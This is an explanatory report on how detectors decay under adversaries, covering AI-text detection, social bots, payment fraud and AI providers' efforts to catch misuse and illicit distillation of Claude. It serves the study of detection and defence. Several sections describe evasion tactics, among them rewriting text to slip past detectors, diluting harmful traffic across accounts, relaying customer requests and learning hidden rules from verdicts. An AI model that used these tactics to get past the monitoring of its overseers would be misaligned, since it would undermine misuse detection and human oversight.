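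Regular retraining did not stop evasion. In a simulation of three rounds, Ren and colleagues retrained a conventional detector on all the rewritten text from earlier rounds, with correct labels, and then searched for new rewrites that would get past it. The search took more attempts in later rounds but succeeded every time. In the last round the detector caught 49.2% of AI sentences.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

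The proposed alternative is test-time adaptation, which updates a detector on the texts it is judging, before anyone has labelled them. A detector adapted this way caught 93.3% of the rewrites that brought Pangram down to 27.0%.

Suppose a journal has a collection of abstracts it knows to be human and receives 1,000 new submissions. The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human abstracts from the submissions, with high scores for text that resembles the known human abstracts.
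2. Find a score that AI text almost never reaches. If 30% of the known human abstracts score above it but only 12% of the submissions do, about 12/30, or 40%, of the submissions are human.
3. Set aside the 400 submissions with the highest scores as probably human, treat the other 600 as AI text, and train the classifier again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the estimated share and the classifier improve together.

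The classifier can learn only what the AI submissions have in common, because the human submissions come from the same distribution as the known human abstracts. One rewritten abstract may pass as human when judged alone, but hundreds of abstracts from the same model or rewriting tool share patterns that stand out in a batch. A second version of the method also uses labelled AI text from older models.

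The method depends on several assumptions. Human and AI text must still be separable, because the method can only find a difference that exists. The known human text must resemble the human part of the incoming text, or the classifier will mistake new human habits for AI. Some range of scores must contain only human text, or the estimated share in step 2 will be wrong. The AI text must be plentiful and uniform enough to form a pattern. In the evasion experiments, between half and three-quarters of the unlabelled sentences were AI-written, which is more than most schools or journals should expect. A separate analysis found that relatively small amounts were enough. Ren and colleagues also warn that someone could submit misleading text to corrupt the updates.

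Both detectors had false positive rates too high for accusing individual authors. In the last round of the simulation, the adaptive detector had a recall of 99% and a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. The conventional detector's figures imply about 11%, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect.

The adaptive detector also had the advantage of moving last. It was tested on rewrites aimed at its previous state, after it had been given unlabelled examples of them, while the conventional detector was tested on rewrites aimed at its current state. Ren and colleagues regard moving last as the whole point of the method. When they kept the adaptive detector's unlabelled batch fixed, the search found rewrites that evaded it too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that rewritten text stayed separable, but weaker evidence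 that an adaptive detector would keep working against people who can respond to each update.

### Drift in human writing

Detectors learn what human writing looks like mainly from text written before 2022, because nobody can be sure that later text is human-written. But human writing has kept changing since then. To measure how such change affects detection, Ren and colleagues trained detectors as if language models had spread in 2010, and tested them on abstracts from 2010 to 2020.

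Over the decade, the share of human sentences that an ordinary detector correctly passed fell from 85.9% to 73.4%, so false positives nearly doubled. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written gave 2.3% of sentences for the 2010 abstracts and 15.1% for the 2020 abstracts, when the true share was close to zero. This is natural drift in legitimate text, and researchers who mistook it for AI use would wrongly conclude that AI use had grown.

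When the adaptive method started from known AI text instead of known human text, it correctly classified about 90% of human sentences as human in both years. By this measure, human and AI writing had not become harder to separate, although the reversed method was worse at detecting AI text. Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive detector did. The true rise is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's.

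### Why other tests report almost no errors

Commercial detectors did much better in several other evaluations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open-source detector on six kinds of text, from news and novels to restaurant reviews. According to the news site The Decoder, Pangram's error rates were almost zero on medium and long passages. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only tool that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that all three commercial tools did worse on passages of under 50 words.

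*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the next generation of the product. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996. The AUROC may come from a harder test set. An outside check in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) supports the low false positive rate, as Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. However, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the AI text in languages other than English.

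General-purpose language models have become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it, without training them for the task. On 36,427 documents from 24 public data sets, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One author works at Pangram, but the human and AI labels come from existing data sets.

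The same study found that as language models got better at generating text, they also got better at detecting it, which the 2023 forecast left out. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Fable 5.2 could also name the company behind 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, so each company's models still write in a recognisable way.

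The choice of test texts explains much of the disagreement between these results and those of Ren and colleagues. Pangram 3.3 is a useful example because several groups tested its small update, 3.3.2. The paper *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own results. Epoch AI, a research group, tested version 3.3.2 in June 2026 on text from three leading chat models, some written from short prompts and some in imitation of particular authors. Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version on their rewritten abstracts.

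| AI text | Tested by | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing in the company's test set | Masrour and colleagues | 100% |
| Blogs, fiction and science from short prompts | Epoch AI | 100% |
| Fiction imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 99% |
| Scientific writing imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 75% |
| Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | Nakajima and Mizuno | 94% |
| Abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | Nakajima and Mizuno | 20% |

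The detector hardly ever flagged human text in the two outside tests (none of 495 passages and one of 5,000 abstracts), so differences in strictness don't explain the spread in results. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss and Nakajima and Mizuno did not, so the 20% would, if anything, be worse under Epoch's rule. Muse-Glimmer came out about three months after Pangram 3.3, but release date doesn't fully explain the results, since it wasn't significantly related to the miss rate across the 23 versions. The miss rate seems to depend on how closely a text resembles the detector's training data. Scientific abstracts are also harder than most genres, and the studies with the worst results mostly use them.

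The threshold also matters in other comparisons. Pangram accepts many misses so that it almost never flags human writing, while Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors flag 1% of human abstracts. Pangram says several of its internal models catch rewritten text almost perfectly but wrongly flag more human writing, which it gives as a reason for not using them. A miss by its commercial detector is therefore poor evidence that the text can't be told apart from human writing.

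### Instruction tuning and rewriting tools

Language models first learn to predict human text, which brings the distribution of their output closer to that of human writing. The forecast's reasoning fits this stage well. Developers then train the resulting "base model" to follow instructions and give answers people like. This second stage, called instruction tuning, changes how the model writes.

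In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, continue human texts from their first sentence. Pangram gave the base model's continuations an average human probability of 98.8%, and the instruction-tuned model's 17.1%. GPTZero's figures were 96.7% and 30.3%. The researchers conclude that current detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning more than to any permanent mark of machine writing. This may be why the forecast has failed so far, because the models most people use are not trained only to sound like typical human writers. It also means that the signal depends on how developers choose to train their models, which they could change. But the researchers tested only existing detectors and did not train one on base-model text, so their result doesn't show whether the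 signal is gone or the detectors are outdated.

The same limit applies to most tests of commercial rewriting tools, which customers use to make AI text pass as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Google model produce three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 caught between 80% and 87% of them. After a rewriting tool processed the same texts, Pangram and GPTZero each caught at most 4%. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the tool had preserved the meaning. Pangram says its version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 such tools, according to The Decoder. If outside tests confirm that figure, much of the earlier failure was again due to an outdated detector.

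Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, provide more direct evidence that a signal survives rewriting. They compared 92 passages by US government agencies with AI versions that an open rewriting model had processed. Four established detectors had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.69, while Jev, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, reached 0.864. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the human passages, Jev detected 57% of the rewrites, so TV is at least about 0.5. That level of separation would be too low for judging individual authors, but it is far from convergence. A detector trained on such rewrites might do better.

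Rewriting can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial tools and found that each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Someone who needs accurate text has to check and correct the result. But the tools that evaded detectors best were not clearly the least accurate, so better tools may reduce this work without becoming easier to detect.

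### Whether AI text has converged on human text

The studies repeatedly found that detectors became outdated. New models and deliberate rewriting both caused large falls in recall, and changes in human writing raised false positives. Detectors recovered most of the lost performance when researchers retrained them on the new text or adapted them to it. None of the studies shows a general loss of separability between human and AI writing, and the near-perfect detection of text from 2026 models is direct evidence against such a loss for ordinary rewritten abstracts.

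There is less evidence about text deliberately made to resemble human writing. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Pangram caught only 3% of the output of models trained to match a single author's style. That figure, like the ones for base models, comes from a fixed detector. Training a detector on such text would show whether the forecast is coming true for it. We should expect to see separability loss in this kind of text first. Ren and colleagues leave open whether AI and human writing will eventually converge.

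A different kind of overlap is already growing as more honest authors use AI tools. Schools and journals usually want to know whether someone broke a rule, and AI wording is becoming a weaker proxy for that, even if detectors can recognise it perfectly. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, which some institutions allow, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models were involved in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

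## Monitoring accounts on social networks, in payments and on AI services

Detectors of AI text often have only the text, but social networks, payment companies and AI services can also see who sent an item, what else that user did and which other accounts behave the same way. They increasingly need this information because many harmful users now send posts, payments and requests that look ordinary individually. Judging a whole session, an account or a group of accounts adds signals that no single item contains. It also lets weak evidence build up, since n independent events together have √n times the d′ of one event. But legitimate users also share tools, follow trends and work in teams, so judging larger units produces false alarms of its own.

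### Social bots

Social networks went through this change early. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes how the first detectors of automated accounts, from about 2010, scored each account separately. This worked because early bots had few followers, bare profiles and obvious signs of automation. By 2016, bots used stolen photographs, had real followers and posted mostly harmless messages and an occasional malicious one.

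*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) measured how much harder newer bots were to find on Twitter. One group of 991 accounts promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. The accounts posted song lyrics and quotations like ordinary users, but they all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes.

The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to classify about 4,300 accounts. They recognised 91% of older spambots but only 24% of newer ones, and wrongly flagged 8% of genuine accounts. The gap between recall and the false positive rate therefore fell from 83 percentage points to 16. The true drop may be somewhat smaller, because participants had to pass a test that used older spambots, which selected for people who were good at spotting them. Twitter had suspended 99% of one group of older spambots and fewer than 5% of each newer group, although most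 accounts in another older group had also survived.

The researchers then tested several automated detectors on two sets of accounts, each half genuine and half bots. The bots in one set retweeted the candidate, and those in the other advertised products sold on Amazon.

| Method | Compares accounts with each other | Political bots caught | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, a public detection service | No | 21% | 95% |
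| Classifier designed for evolving bots | No | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering, mainly by text | Yes | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | Yes | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA" | Yes | 97% | 86% |

Digital DNA, the team's own method, writes each account's actions as a string of letters, for example one letter for a tweet, another for a reply and a third for a retweet. It looks for long sequences that many accounts share. One account's string can look normal, but hundreds of unconnected people are unlikely to tweet, reply and retweet in the same order for long.

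The comparison favours the group methods because the researchers had identified the newer bots by looking for similar behaviour across accounts, which is the same kind of evidence these methods use. All the bots in each set also belonged to one campaign. The classifier designed for evolving bots had been trained on older bots and not retrained on the newer ones, so its failure shows that it was outdated but doesn't show that individual bot accounts no longer differ from genuine ones. BotOrNot's 95% on the Amazon bots suggests that some still differed, although its other reported scores on that set are inconsistent.

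Cresci notes that methods for analyzing groups of accounts can miss small groups of loosely coordinated bots, and that highly coordinated people can look automated.

Cheap language models have since made the text of posts easier to fake. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared text with account history on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used account age, follower counts, profile settings and the form of the username had an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used the profile description and a sample tweet. A classifier that used all of these features had an AUROC of 0.981, so the text added almost nothing. When Katyal edited the bots' tweets to match human ones in features such as links and hashtags, the text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The account classifier's AUROC stayed the same because it doesn't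 use the text.

A fairer test would let bot operators change account histories too. Katyal's study doesn't cover stolen accounts or bots that build up a history over time. Its data also make bots easier to detect than they are today. In this old sample, 46% of the human accounts were verified but only 1% of the bots were, and platforms now sell verification.

Adversaries may also be able to imitate networks of connections. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) used language models to simulate bots that form realistic connections with each other and with other users. Detectors that analyse such networks had F1 scores of 60–70% on these bots, compared with 85–95% on older data sets. Because the bots were simulated, the results don't show how many real operators do this.

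### Camouflage in payment networks

A fraudster can copy an honest customer's habits, but has less control over which other accounts interact with theirs. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, use this to detect fraud. They define an account's context as the average features of the accounts it interacts with. Among legitimate accounts, an account's own features and its context tend to be correlated. The detector learns this relationship from accounts presumed to be legitimate, so it needs no examples of fraud, and it flags any account whose context doesn't fit its features.

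They tested the detector on about 153,000 Ethereum cryptocurrency wallets, 0.7% of which were used for phishing, and on 11,000 Reddit users, 3.3% of whom had been banned. Neither dataset comes from a card payment network, and the attacks were simulated. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate accounts, the detector caught at least 98% of attackers who copied the features of legitimate accounts but had random contacts. When attackers instead linked themselves to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts, it caught 97% on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit.

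Bayram and Cordy then gradually replaced the revealing part of the attackers' context with camouflage. Detection fell below 50% once camouflage made up about 56% of the context on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit. If all contacts count equally, a wallet with 100 revealing contacts would need about 130 innocent-looking ones to reach that point. How hard it is to add them probably depends on the service. Anyone can send a small sum to a popular wallet, but it is harder to persuade established customers to pay a new account.

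The threshold is also too loose for many uses. At a base rate of 0.7%, a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 5% give a precision of only 12%. The detector needs a fairly clean set of legitimate accounts to learn from. When up to 10% of those accounts were fraudulent, its recall against wallets that linked to well-connected accounts fell from 97% to 39%.

### Late fraud labels

Some contamination is hard to avoid because fraud labels arrive late. Chargebacks take weeks because cardholders first have to notice a payment and dispute it. Bayram and Cordy say that harmful accounts typically operate for days or weeks before anyone flags them, and that some are never reported. The service records an account as legitimate until someone flags it.

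Delays in reporting fraud make a detector's recent performance look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases are reported first. Suppose that 1,000 payments in November were fraudulent and that customers have reported 500 of them by early December. The detector flagged 400 of those 500, but only 200 of the 500 not yet reported, which are harder to notice. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 60%. If the service retrains the detector now, the training data will also label the 500 unreported fraudulent payments as legitimate.

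Waiting two months would correct many of the labels, but the training data would then lack the latest tactics. Bayram and Cordy avoid this by training only on accounts that have existed for some time without an abuse report. This removes some fraud from the training data but leaves fraud that nobody reports. Blocking payments creates another gap in the labels, because customers don't dispute payments that never went through, so the service may never learn which were legitimate.

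### From single requests to sessions

AI services face an extreme version of the same problem, because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. Over two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who were told that everyone on the service was human. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

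Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, proposes classifying whole user sessions instead of single requests. A single prompt that sets off a safety filter might be a researcher's curiosity, a typing error or the start of an attack. A session shows how refusals accumulate, how regular the gaps between requests are and what time of day the user is active. Lee rejects classifying an account's whole history because that would hide when an attack began.

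There is no public data set of labelled misuse to test this on. Lee points out that a provider who released one would reveal how much misuse had got through and show adversaries what its detectors look for. Lee therefore simulated sessions for an invented provider. About 98% were benign, and the rest covered eight kinds of misuse. Lee measured the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. It scored 0.993, while guessing would score about 0.02.

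The detector was finding patterns that Lee had built into the simulation, so 0.993 doesn't measure how separable real sessions are. Lee got a more useful result, 0.313, by scoring the same detector against the late and partly wrong labels that a real team would have. An operator with such labels could mistake an almost perfect detector for a poor one, and would struggle to notice if it later got worse.

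Lee leaves campaigns that span many accounts to future work, because a campaign is a property of the whole group of accounts and a session detector examines only one account's part. A session detector would also have difficulty with the dating apps, because the harm lay in what the company told its customers elsewhere.

### Illicit distillation

The best-documented campaigns that use many accounts involve distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale collection of answers from another company's model to train one's own. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists the common methods and warns that each also has benign uses. For example, someone who asks a model to grade thousands of answers may be collecting training data or testing their own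 product.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Thousands of honest users could have written it, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

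The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which reduced the harmful share of each account's traffic. Banning an account had little effect because the network replaced it.

The September report describes the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which used two main pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The number of banned accounts would have made the enforcement look successful even though the campaign continued. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified network did not serve only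 one company.

These reports cover only what Anthropic found, and neither gives a recall or false positive rate for its detection. The totals can also change greatly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Some of the increase to 151 million is probably later traffic, and some may be earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet found or attributed.

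Anthropic also has an interest in these accusations, because the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the campaigns in the February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the accusations are meant to hold back China's AI industry. SenseTime is itself accused in the September report. Tian's objections concern Anthropic's motives and the wide legitimate use of distillation more than the evidence about the accounts. Outsiders can't verify the attributions, because the reports do not include the account data behind them.

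### Finding groups from their requests

Anthropic relied heavily on network addresses, payment details and other metadata to link accounts. If a distiller disguises all of these, the provider can only examine the requests themselves. Many earlier detectors assume that each account is either entirely benign or entirely malicious, which fails when a reseller mixes both kinds of traffic in one account. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) avoids this assumption by comparing windows of incoming traffic, regardless of sender, with past windows of benign traffic. When it raises an alarm, the operator still has to work out which accounts are responsible.

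Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to identify the accounts as well. The monitor summarises the topics of each account's requests and looks for a group of accounts whose topics differ from the previous month's traffic in the same direction. Khilar tested it on real conversations from a public log, to which he added 50 simulated accounts that worked together and sent no more requests than typical users.

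Detectors that judged one account at a time caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. On 17 later weeks not used in the design, three versions of the group monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When ordinary requests made up half of each account's traffic, two versions caught nothing, but the third still caught the campaign in about half of the weeks or more. None of the three versions reliably detected a campaign built from real users' requests, selected to include more of the useful topics.

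Khilar attributes these results to similar patterns in legitimate use. Hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive legitimate group. In one test, a simulated legitimate team that sent a standard set of maths test problems from three or ten accounts set off one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. When the monitor shows that accounts are acting together, the operator still has to find out why.

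The test also made the campaigns easier to find than they would be on a large service. Colluding accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 among 100,000 would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when the share was 2.5% or less. The best version's detection rate also fell from 98% to 32% if a campaign was already present and slowly growing during the weeks used to set the threshold.

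Request monitoring did better when combined with other evidence. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might have linked through payments, the method found 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result assumes the provider knows the campaign's size, and Khilar chose the thresholds with hindsight.

Hiding also made the campaigns less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that evaded every detector improved the model's maths score by at most 42% as much as a simple campaign of the same size, because the distiller had few requests that were both useful for training and typical of real users. That reason is general, but the percentage is rough because it comes from one small model and one maths test.

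### Relayed customer requests

A company with its own customers doesn't have this shortage. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showed the users Claude's answers. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model and later replayed their saved conversations to Claude.

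The table gives the average activity per account for three of the campaigns, calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay, over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

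A simple volume limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, whose requests also all contained the same prompt. Six requests a day is ordinary use, and the requests that Moonshot relayed came from real people with real tasks. Analysis of the wording cannot distinguish such a request from one that its author sent directly to Claude.

Larger samples of text don't necessarily help either. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some legitimate group of accounts sends requests with exactly the same joint distribution as the relay's. A monitor that catches the relay with probability p also flags that group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least a share πp of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, p can be at most α/π. With α at 1% and π at 20%, the monitor catches the relay at most 5% of the time. Khilar proves this bound for any test based on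 the requests alone.

Such legitimate groups are plausible, because any business that builds an app on Claude also forwards its customers' requests. The provider has to rely on metadata, on signs that thousands of accounts serve one operator, or on knowing who the customer is. A real relay may still leave traces in the text, such as by mixing many people's unfinished conversations in one account or forwarding only the most valuable requests. Khilar didn't simulate relays, so we don't know how much these traces would help. Moonshot also sent Claude further requests to recover the reasoning behind saved answers, and a detector can look for those because no customer wrote them.

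Buying the data leaves even less to detect, because the buyer never has to contact the model and the provider can only look for the intermediary. Anthropic says SenseTime acquired transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

### Anthropic's responses

In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation requests and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies and tightened verification for the types of account that distillers exploited most. By September it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it could act against a whole network instead of banning accounts one by one. It could also require users to prove their identity when it saw signs of resale or access from an unsupported country.

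Other measures make the answers less valuable to distillers without identifying them. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and newer models restrict how new accounts can alter the conversation that precedes it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article by 许, reports that in Anthropic's own test, a model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries reduce what a distiller gains, but leave much of it.

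In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this figure covers the reasoning text distillers extracted, not all of Claude's answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about, so its count would fall whether some distillers stopped or switched to methods it can't see.

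The October announcement gives a false positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, but doesn't give its recall. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could still block up to a million of every billion legitimate ones. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and now charges for the requests it blocks, which makes repeated probing more expensive. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

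Distillers who meet stronger defences can switch to less protected models. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Zhipu's employees moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both models to be weaker.

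## Choosing signals and defences that last

When recall falls, an operator can retrain the detector, switch to signals that adversaries can't easily change, reveal less about how detection works, create a new signal or reduce what adversaries gain from undetected activity. Anthropic has used most of these measures against distillation. The measures address different causes of decay, so it helps to compare a frozen detector with a refitted one before choosing.

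### Retraining

Retraining updates an outdated detector. The main burden is getting fresh labels, although some detectors, including some for AI-written text, can adapt to unlabelled cases. *REPLICANT* tested how well retraining works when adversaries also disguise their malware.

The study used seven detectors and 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. Its attack program adds pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one until the detector no longer flags it. The program learns by trial and error which pieces to add. It never removes code, so the malware still works.

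Clean performance in the table is the F1 for undisguised apps, averaged over the years after training (the A-AUT, here on a scale from 0 to 100). Attack success is the share of malware that gets past the detector when disguised, counting only malware that the detectors caught undisguised. One version of the attack had full access to the detector, and the other had access only to its verdicts.

| Training | Clean performance | Attack success with full access | Attack success with verdicts only |
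|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on 400 new labels | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Disguised malware at the start, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Disguised malware at the start, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with new disguises every month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining almost doubled performance on undisguised samples but hardly affected how often attacks succeeded. Adversarial training, which adds disguised malware to the training data, did the opposite. Ordinary retraining then undid part of this protection, so the best method also generated new disguises every month and trained on them.

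The attackers kept the same learned tactics throughout and didn't respond to the updated detectors, so 0.6% is probably too optimistic for a real adversary. In a separate test, attackers with full access got past hardened detectors about 10% of the time, or 16% with an older attack method. Hardening also works mainly against the tricks in the training data. When defenders and attackers had the same half of the available code fragments, 8.7% of attacks succeeded, but 91.3% did when the attackers had the other half as well. Hardening also lowered the average F1 in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

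Tests on ordinary malware don't reveal this weakness, so operators have to attack each new version themselves, including with tricks they left out of its training.

### Signals that are expensive to remove

The two-signal example showed that a weaker signal can outlast a stronger one if it costs adversaries more to change. Choosing such signals addresses separability loss before it happens, but it usually lowers recall at first.

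One way to make evasion harder is to stop giving accounts credit for things that are easy to add. Suppose the example service adds 7 points for scripted messages and 5 for a new card, subtracts 3 for a complete profile, and blocks any account with 10 points or more. A fraudster with 12 points fills in a profile, drops to 9 and passes. In a monotone detector, adding a feature can never lower the score, so the fraudster would stay at 12 points and have to remove something incriminating to pass. But an honest user with 12 points would also stay blocked, however genuine their profile.

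*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a monotone detector for Android malware. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest number in each position across all the features. The malware score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding harmless code can only raise these maxima or leave them unchanged, so it can't lower the score.

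None of five attack methods got past this detector, even when they could insert up to 100 code fragments into each app. The strongest attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against a similar detector without the monotone constraint. When not under attack, however, the monotone detector had an F1 of 38.4, about a fifth lower than the other detector's 48.1. Other monotone detectors lost between 23% and 65% of their F1.

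Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much malware is disguised. Herzog and colleagues also let attackers disguise every malicious app while both detectors kept retraining on newly labelled apps, some of them disguised. The unconstrained detector's F1 fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when attackers also avoided the borderline scores that would get an app sent for labelling. The monotone detector's F1 stayed at 38.4. If F1 falls in proportion to the share of malware that is disguised, the monotone detector becomes the better choice once that share passes roughly 55% to 85%. The case for the monotone detector is much stronger if disguised apps never reach the people who label apps, because the unconstrained detector then keeps missing almost all the disguised ones.

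The guarantee covers only additions. Attackers may find ways to evade detection by removing or hiding the incriminating features. They could also put malicious-looking features into harmless apps, so that a retrained detector learns to ignore those features.

Other signals are hard to remove because the harmful purpose depends on them. A fraudster can send messages more slowly but can't do without them. In *Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware, irregular timing defeated a detector that relied on timing, but a count of suspicious events still caught the malware. Let q_b be the share of legitimate events that look suspicious and q_a the higher share among the adversary's events. The number of events that the count needs is

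N* = (z_α + z_π)² · q_b(1 − q_b)/(q_a − q_b)²,

where z_α and z_π depend on the false positive rate and the recall that the operator wants. With q_b at 10%, q_a at 20%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, N* is about 170. A fraudster who needs 500 messages to make a profit reaches that count a third of the way through, whether they send 5 messages a day or 50. Slowing down delays the fraud as much as it delays detection.

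Dilution works better for the fraudster. Mixing in an equal number of innocent messages halves the difference between the two shares and raises N* to about 690. The fraudster can then send about 345 harmful messages before detection instead of 170. Splitting the messages across several accounts also works unless the service can link the accounts. An operator should therefore watch for the same amount of harm spread over a growing number of accounts.

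### Hiding scores and verdicts

An adversary who learns from each failure needs far fewer attempts than one who doesn't. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) describes an extreme case in which every defence stops an attacker once, and the failed attempt reveals how to beat it. Getting past five defences then takes ten attempts. If the attacker learned nothing from failures and each defence let through one attempt in ten at random, getting past all five would take 100,000 attempts on average.

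Withholding information slows adversaries' learning, so it helps against adversarial drift, but hiding only the scores achieves little. In *REPLICANT*, attackers who prepared a disguise using their own detector and submitted it without feedback got past the real detector 43% of the time. Attackers who could submit up to twenty versions and learned only whether each one passed succeeded 79% of the time. Operators who block harmful activity as soon as they detect it show adversaries which attempts pass, even if they never reveal a score.

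A fixed rule is also hard to keep secret for long. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can learn it too, to any desired accuracy. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulates this on card-fraud data. A hidden rule worked well at first but lost its advantage once people had pooled about 100 of its decisions, even though 5% of their reports were wrong.

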